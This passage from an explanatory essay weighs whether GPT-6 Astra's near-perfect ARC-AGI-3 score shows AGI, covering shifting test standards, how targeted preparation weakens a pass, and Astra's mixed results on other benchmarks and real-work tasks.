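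Some of ARC Prize's publicity is consistent with this reply. When it presented its plans for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation wrote that AGI has not arrived as long as machines still lag far behind people. Strictly speaking, this leaves open whether AGI will have arrived once machines catch up.

ARC Prize went further when it released its data on human players. It wrote that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human" and called its benchmarks the tools for measuring the remaining gap. A reader who believed both statements would expect a system that closed the measured gap to be AGI. The foundation also called itself "The North Star to AGI" and said its benchmark measures general intelligence. People who read this publicity and then heard that a near-perfect score wasn't AGI had some reason to feel misled, even though the foundation had given that caveat all along.

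The charge is more clearly justified for the pronoun test. Levesque had argued that it was hard to game and a better test of understanding than Turing's, so a pass was supposed to mean a great deal. After machines passed, the test's makers said that a pass didn't even show common sense. They were right to change their minds once they knew how the systems worked, and Kocijan and colleagues admit that the early sceptics had been correct. Still, the change is a good reason to be cautious when a test's designers promise in advance what a pass will prove.

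Supporters of AI can also change the standard for AGI, by lowering it. TechSpot reports that Huang had already claimed AGI in March, citing the success of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and that he later dismissed the milestone as senseless. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Walsh agreed with Altman's description but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

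### What would make a pass more telling

If a system has a 20% chance of being AGI before the test, and an AGI would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance to about 69% when non-AGI systems pass 10% of the time. If non-AGI systems pass 60% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 27%.

How much a pass shows therefore depends heavily on how easily a system without general intelligence could get one. Such a system is much less likely to pass if its developers have neither seen the test nor prepared for anything like it. The Decoder describes a solver from the company Poetiq that had GPT-5.2 write a program for each ARC puzzle, ran and corrected the program, and combined several independent runs. Poetiq acknowledged that the solver was specialised but said the broader system behind it was designed for general use. If that broader system succeeded on a new kind of task without being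 changed, that would be good evidence for Poetiq's claim.

A commenter on Hacker News quotes Chollet as having predicted that a leading model would saturate ARC-AGI-3 "in about a year", depending on how much companies explicitly targeted it. Astra did so in about six months. Chollet took this as a sign that AI was progressing faster than he had expected, but as his prediction allowed, targeted preparation could also explain the result, and outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI had prepared for such games. A cleaner test would fix the model and harness first, then have independent designers invent a new kind of task and try it on people as well as on the model.

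Success on unrelated tests would also help show general capability, but Astra's record on them was mixed. It far outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ARC-AGI-3, but the two models were almost level on the Artificial Analysis index in September. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents. Astra did better against its rivals on a later version of the index, scoring 57 in November, just behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 59 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Astra was among the best models overall, but it made no leap on this broad measure like the one it made on ARC-AGI-3.

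Results in real work would be most directly relevant to OpenAI's definition. According to EconoTimes, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80% on errands such as shopping and budgeting, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Users wrote the errands and the marking criteria, but OpenAI designed the test and published its own models' scores. On an independent version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position.

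GPT-6.2, Astra's successor, shows why a model's performance at work needs a separate test. ARC Prize lists it at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where players must discover the goal for themselves. Yet thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its users want. This is a blogger's summary of mostly negative feedback, not a controlled study. The contrast is still plausible, because players are told when they reach a game's goal, whereas a user may notice only much later that the model did the wrong job. Employers could test for this by giving the model and experienced staff the same loosely described jobs, then having the people who wanted the work judge the results without knowing who did them.
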